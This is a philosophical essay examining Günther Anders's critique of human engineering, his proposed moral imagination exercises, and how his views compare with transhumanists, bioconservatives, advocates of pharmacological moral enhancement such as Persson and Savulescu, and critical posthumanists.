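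A reader who commented on Blackford's post added that being able to change one's whole mental and ethical outlook at will is not much like taking up weight-lifting. More's sixth amendment would reshape people's motives, but a person can judge whether a change advances his values only if those values stay fixed while he judges.

Dawsey's complaint about capitalism also applies to the warehouse worker's case, because a manager set the speed of the sorting machine. Dawsey asks where competition and surplus value are in Anders's account, and suspects him of a "fetishism of technology". Anders's best defence is in passages that Dawsey himself quotes. Anders wrote during the Cold War that products were transforming and liquidating the human being in East and West alike, and that it would be absurd to separate a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. If he was right about the East,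 abolishing private ownership would not be enough to end the trouble, though ownership may still matter.

Some readers think that Anders was criticizing capitalism all along. According to TripleAmpersand, he held that the drive for profit widens the gap, and *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* finds warnings about capitalist technologies in his work. The Public Discourse essayist even finds Anders too Marxist for assuming that women who wear make-up have turned themselves into commodities. His remarks on make-up and shop windows, where goods for sale set the standard, give these readings some support, but he treats class as irrelevant when he discusses the bomb.

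Critics of transhumanism can accept Dawsey's point by changing the first step of the analysis, so that people judge themselves by standards that the makers and owners of devices have set. Babich partly does this when she notes that Kurzweil sells technology. Critics can then also check who profits when people begin to regard an ordinary capacity as a deficiency. A company that sold memory implants might well have to persuade customers that their memories were too small, whereas a company with a cure for ageing would also make a great deal of money but would not have to create the demand.

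## Did Anders oppose remaking human beings?

The Viennese philosopher Mona Singer, quoted in Herresthal's *Günther Anders und die posthumane Verwicklung* (2024), thinks Anders would probably join the bioconservatives in opposing the transhumanists if he were alive today. Bioconservatives see radically new dangers in technologies that alter the body. In *Was vom Transhumanismus übrigbleibt* (2020), Singer counts among them Jürgen Habermas, who warns of a liberal eugenics; Francis Fukuyama, who fears the breeding of human beings; and Michael Sandel.

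Anders shares their alarm but rejects one reason for it. In the essay on shame, he writes that anyone who hears a "metaphysical conservative" in his argument has missed the point. He denies that things ought to stay as they are merely because they are that way. In his view, natural science has left us a world beyond good and evil, in which our moral concerns drift like "metaphysical cut flowers" and matter only to us. Species mutate freely in nature, and their constancy seems to matter little there. Even if every species had stayed the same until now, it wouldn't follow that we should keep them that way.

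Following the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, Singer likewise argues that appeals to "human nature" cannot rule out technologies that alter the body. The phrase can mean our essence, our biological equipment or the way people behave, and those who appeal to it usually mix these up. A transhumanist can also reply that human nature consists in overcoming biology. Since Anders agrees with Singer here, someone who defends the body simply because it is natural can't cite him in support.

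Anders objects that people alter themselves for the sake of their devices and take the devices as their model. In doing so, he says, they stop using themselves as the measure and limit or give up their freedom. Singer's history of the word "cyborg" contains a clear example. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline introduced the word at a 1960 symposium on space flight, on the premise that rebuilding the body for the spacecraft was more promising than designing the spacecraft around the body. Anders had condemned those priorities four years earlier. His objection doesn't apply to a malaria vaccine, which alters the body but isn't taken to suit a machine.

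However, the passage leaves unclear what "ourselves as the measure" refers to if human nature binds nobody. Freedom is the obvious candidate, but a page earlier Anders says that we can no longer, as Kant could, base human freedom on our not quite belonging to nature. He might mean only the ordinary freedom to set one's own purposes, which needs no metaphysics. He doesn't say so, but the objection works best on that reading.

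Anders also makes his contrast between shame and pride less sharp. He calls the human engineer's attitude "hybrid humility", a mixture of arrogance and humility, and compares him to someone who commits suicide. Many religions forbid suicide, he says, because the person diminishes himself in a way that only the highest powers are entitled to. On this account, Sandel's complaint about mastery is half right, because degrading oneself so thoroughly takes a good deal of presumption.

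### No fixed nature, but a fixed body

Anders's early view of human beings as indefinite and free seems at odds with his later criticism of human engineering. He held that people have no world ready-made for them and so always need new identities. Zill, in *Vom Verschwinden des Menschen*, calls this kind of view a negative anthropology. If people are artificial by nature, it is hard to see why another artificial change would be wrong. Herresthal reports that the philosopher Andreas Beinsteiner has asked why someone who believed this later attacked attempts at optimisation so fiercely.

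The 1956 introduction, which says that the human bodily type has limited adaptability, conflicts with Anders's early view less than it seems to. The early view is mainly about how people live, and the introduction is about the body and capacities they have to live with. The bomber pilot who fled to a monastery exchanged one whole way of life for another, and no instinct had prescribed either. But his body stayed the same, and he was still unable to take in what he had done. The limits Anders has in mind apply to imagination, feeling and responsibility as well as to the body.

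The passage on adaptability is still not much use as an argument against enhancement. It describes what people can't do, and by Anders's own rule no prohibition follows from that. It does support his warning that devices may require more of us than we can manage, but a transhumanist can accept the warning and answer that genetic engineering will change those limits. Anders then needs an objection that would hold even if the alteration succeeded, and he can't base it on the limits.

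Beinsteiner (2019), in *Cyborg agency*, reads Anders as diagnosing a shift in how people make themselves, from education and interpretation to technical and scientific intervention. A boy who is afraid of the dark can learn from his father's stories that the noises come from the heating pipes, or he can take a sedative. Both may help him sleep, but only the stories change what the dark means to him. Beinsteiner thinks that transhumanists and some posthumanists consider only causes and effects, and so overlook the meanings that guide every technical intervention, including their own.

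This explains how Anders could think people artificial and still object to some of the ways they remake themselves. It also fits the motto he gave to human engineering, that interpreting the body is not enough. But the contrast is too simple to settle particular cases. Schools have taught much by drill, and a patient may think for years about what an operation would mean for her. If meaning guides technical interventions anyway, as Beinsteiner says, then intervening isn't wrong in itself. It becomes a problem when nobody asks what the intervention is for, which leads back to Anders's complaint about taking devices as the model.

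### Stretching exercises

Anders's own advice is a harder problem for him, because he too wants people to change themselves by force. In the essay on the bomb, he says the decisive moral task of the day is to train the moral imagination, so that people can picture and feel what they can bring about. Otherwise, he thinks, a person is split into parts. The same man could work in an extermination camp and be a good father without conflict, because the two parts of him were no longer connected.

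Anders proposes "moral stretching exercises", which strain imagination and feeling beyond what they usually achieve. He does not know whether they will work. He says the situation is hopeless if our capacity for feeling is rigid, but he adds that this assumption may come from laziness or an untested theory, and that only a real attempt can show whether it is true.

Anders gives no instructions for the exercise and thinks that none are possible. He can describe only the moment before it begins, when a person sets himself the task and recites to himself what he has so far failed to imagine, to lure out his unwilling imagination and lazy feelings. Anders describes this as a call, but unlike the call of conscience, we make it ourselves. We call across the gap to the faculties left behind, as if they were people who could hear. He says that what happens next cannot be communicated.

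In one exercise, Anders wants us to treat the distant future as already present. He expresses this in a saying from Molussia, a country he invented, "Greet the unborn as your neighbours." We think of next year as the future, but we don't feel that the people of the year 2500 are our descendants or have anything to do with us, even though what we do now may decide whether they live at all.

Anders compares the exercises to the techniques by which mystics transform themselves, with the difference that a mystic wants access to another world and we lack access to things we built ourselves. He also sees the more awkward comparison. His demand, he admits, is strikingly like the violent demands of human engineering that he had so vehemently rejected, but he sees no other way, because the attacker's weapons determine the defender's. He then draws a distinction. Human engineering would make us conform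 to the world of devices, whereas he hopes to "haul in" that world, as one hauls in a line. (The German verb, *einholen*, also means to catch up.)

The pun obscures the fact that the product sets the standard in both essays, which is a difficulty for Anders. In the essay on shame he mocks people for fitting themselves to their devices, but in the essay on the bomb he uses the same German verb to ask them to fit their imagination and feeling to the size of their products. He has a fair answer, though he doesn't spell it out. Training for a higher altitude only enables a pilot to fly higher, whereas a person who manages to feel as much as the size of the bomb demands may then refuse to build or drop it.

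### The same gap, and a drug for it

Ballesteros (2020), in *De Günther Anders al transhumanismo*, points out that the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who defend moral enhancement, closely repeat Anders's diagnosis. Their *Unfit for the Future* also describes a widening gap between what technology lets us do and our moral capacities. Anders says we can murder thousands, imagine perhaps ten dead and mourn one at most. Persson and Savulescu say our compassion for hundreds of sufferers is about as strong as our compassion for one.

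Persson and Savulescu explain the gap by evolution. For some 150,000 years people lived in small groups with simple tools, and the dangers that mattered were nearby. We therefore care most about the people close to us and about the near future. We also feel more responsible for what we do than for what we let happen, and less responsible still when millions of others are doing it too. A village herdsman may graze fewer animals on the common land because he knows his neighbours and can see who cheats, but nobody can watch all the world's motorists. Knowing the facts doesn't help much. They cite a figure of only 11 per cent for the share of Americans who would support the Kyoto Protocol on climate change if it cost them more than 100 dollars a month.

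Ballesteros concludes that much of this restates Anders in the language of biology. The explanations differ more than this conclusion suggests, because Anders also blames the belief in progress and the division of labour, which are much younger than our genes. If he is right, some of the gap could close without changing our biology.

Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice with drugs or genetic changes, if safe ones can be found. They base their hopes on studies of twins, on antidepressants that seemed to make people more cooperative, and above all on the hormone oxytocin. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that people who had inhaled oxytocin entrusted more money to a stranger in an investment game. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including one of the original experimenters, repeated the study with a much larger group and found no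 effect on trust. In a later look through their data, they found hints of an effect on people who already trust little, in a different version of the game, but they said this needed confirming.

The oxytocin spray's failed test removes the best-known piece of evidence, but it doesn't show that no drug could work. As Ballesteros points out, none of these philosophers claims to have one yet. The failed test doesn't put Anders in a stronger position either, because he describes no result that would count as a failure of his exercises.

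### Opposite ends?

Ballesteros defends Anders against the charge that he contradicts himself, arguing that his exercises and human engineering have "diametrically opposed" ends. Unlike human engineering, she says, the exercises are meant to get the moral faculties ahead of production, so that people can regain control and sometimes do without a device.

That difference in ends separates Anders from the man in the low-pressure chamber, but not from Persson and Savulescu. Like him, they want morality to catch up with technology so that people don't destroy themselves, and someone who takes a drug to feel more compassion isn't trying to resemble a machine. If Anders disagrees with them, it must be about something other than these broad ends.

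Ballesteros points to a difference in means. She classes Anders's exercises as education and thinks biological changes go too deep to count as more of the same. This is probably true of altering an embryo's genes, but it is less clear for a pill. Suppose a weapons engineer spent an hour each Sunday trying to grasp what her work could do, and took a drug that helped her picture a burning city. Anders's argument against using devices as a model would not forbid this.

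Experiments on the drugs that advocates of moral enhancement discuss measured trust and cooperation, and Anders thought there was already too much of the wrong kind of cooperation. In his essay on the bomb he argues that modern firms train people to join in conscientiously without asking what the product is for. The employee in the extermination camp believed he had only done a job and had not acted. Anders writes that anyone who wanted to organise another genocide could rely on his contemporaries to turn up. A drug that made such people more trusting might make them better colleagues without making their victims any safer. Persson and Savulescu can reply that they also want a stronger sense of justice. They would then need evidence that a drug makes people refuse an unjust order, which is much harder to show than generosity towards a stranger in a game.

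Persson and Savulescu also differ from Anders over who should administer the treatment. They have argued that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. Anders puts the duty on each individual. Ballesteros traces this difference to what each side fears. Persson and Savulescu worry especially about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and would let a liberal state restrict privacy to stop them. Anders worried about the states that already had the bomb, and held that routine use of listening devices was the beginning of totalitarianism.

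The case of Claude Eatherly, who corresponded with Anders, suggests why this matters. Eatherly flew weather reconnaissance for the attack on Hiroshima and afterwards felt terrible guilt, as Anders thought people should. His contemporaries took his guilt as a sign of madness, and he ended up in a psychiatric institution. If officials had had a drug for correcting moral feelings, they might well have given it to him and not to his untroubled comrades.

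Singer adds an older example of experts who wanted to save the world by improving other people. At a symposium in London in 1962, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg said that most of the scientists there thought the world's population was not intelligent enough to prevent general annihilation, and his colleague Hermann Muller recommended breeding for intelligence. Persson and Savulescu want to make people kinder rather than more intelligent, and they don't propose a breeding programme. But they face a difficulty that Ballesteros calls bootstrapping, which is that the people who would have to use the treatment wisely are the same people who supposedly need it. This is a strong argument against compulsory treatment, but a weaker one against a drug that adults could choose whether to take.

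The last possible difference is that nobody can do Anders's exercise for someone else, since it consists in calling to mind what one has done oneself. Persson and Savulescu deny that a drug would take away any of our freedom. They argue that if we can be free even though causes determine what we do, the drug only causes us to do what we think good more often. If we are free because causes don't fully determine what we do, the drug can't fully determine it either. Ballesteros answers that it matters where a belief about the good comes from, and gives the example of a sect member who kills himself because he expects eternal life. The man does what he thinks good, but we still hesitate to call him free.

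Her example counts against a drug that changes what people believe, but not against one that makes a person less irritable while she goes on thinking for herself. Anders would still want to know whether she had understood anything new. Remorse that comes from picturing the dead is about the dead, and it can help a person decide what to do next. A drug that produced the same unhappiness without the picture would only make her unhappy. So Anders has good grounds for opposing compulsory treatment, and any treatment that replaces the effort of imagining, but no evident grounds for opposing voluntary treatment that supports that effort. A bioconservative who rejects all moral enhancement needs an argument that Anders doesn't provide.

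### Anders among the posthumanists

Herresthal places Anders further from the bioconservatives. In her master's thesis at the University of Vienna, she reads him alongside the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, a leading figure in critical posthumanism, which questions the idea of a fixed human nature with a privileged place in the world. Despite the similar names, Singer treats critical posthumanism and transhumanism as opposed, and calls transhumanism the most extreme technological form of putting humans at the centre. Someone can therefore oppose transhumanists without wanting to preserve human nature, and Herresthal thinks this was Anders's position.

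Her best evidence is in his late writings, where he criticises talk of "the human being" in the singular and demands that, if there is an anthropology, there should be an equivalent for the louse and every other species. But the thought is older than she suggests. In the 1956 introduction, Anders already asks why philosophers may write about the human being, which is just one more empirical species, when people would doubt they were serious if they wrote a "philosophy of the gnat".

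Herresthal also thinks critical posthumanists tend to judge technology too favourably, and that Anders's negative way of thinking could correct this. Both Braidotti and Anders want a future that people can still shape, but she wants to affirm new ways of becoming, while he analyses what hinders them.

A reader who follows her has to leave aside much of the 1956 book. Anders dedicated it to his father, the psychologist William Stern, who had permanently instilled in him the idea of human dignity, and described it as sad pages about the devastation of the human being. He also tells of a man at a conference who called him a romantic for insisting so stubbornly on a humane concept of the human. Anders was appalled that nobody in the room found this strange. He also describes human engineering as the destruction of human beings as human beings, which is awkward for a posthumanist because the charge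 makes sense only if there is something distinctly human to destroy.

This is consistent with Anders's remarks about the louse and the gnat, in which he denies that humans rank above other living things. Denying that doesn't mean ranking humans below a bomb or an aeroplane.
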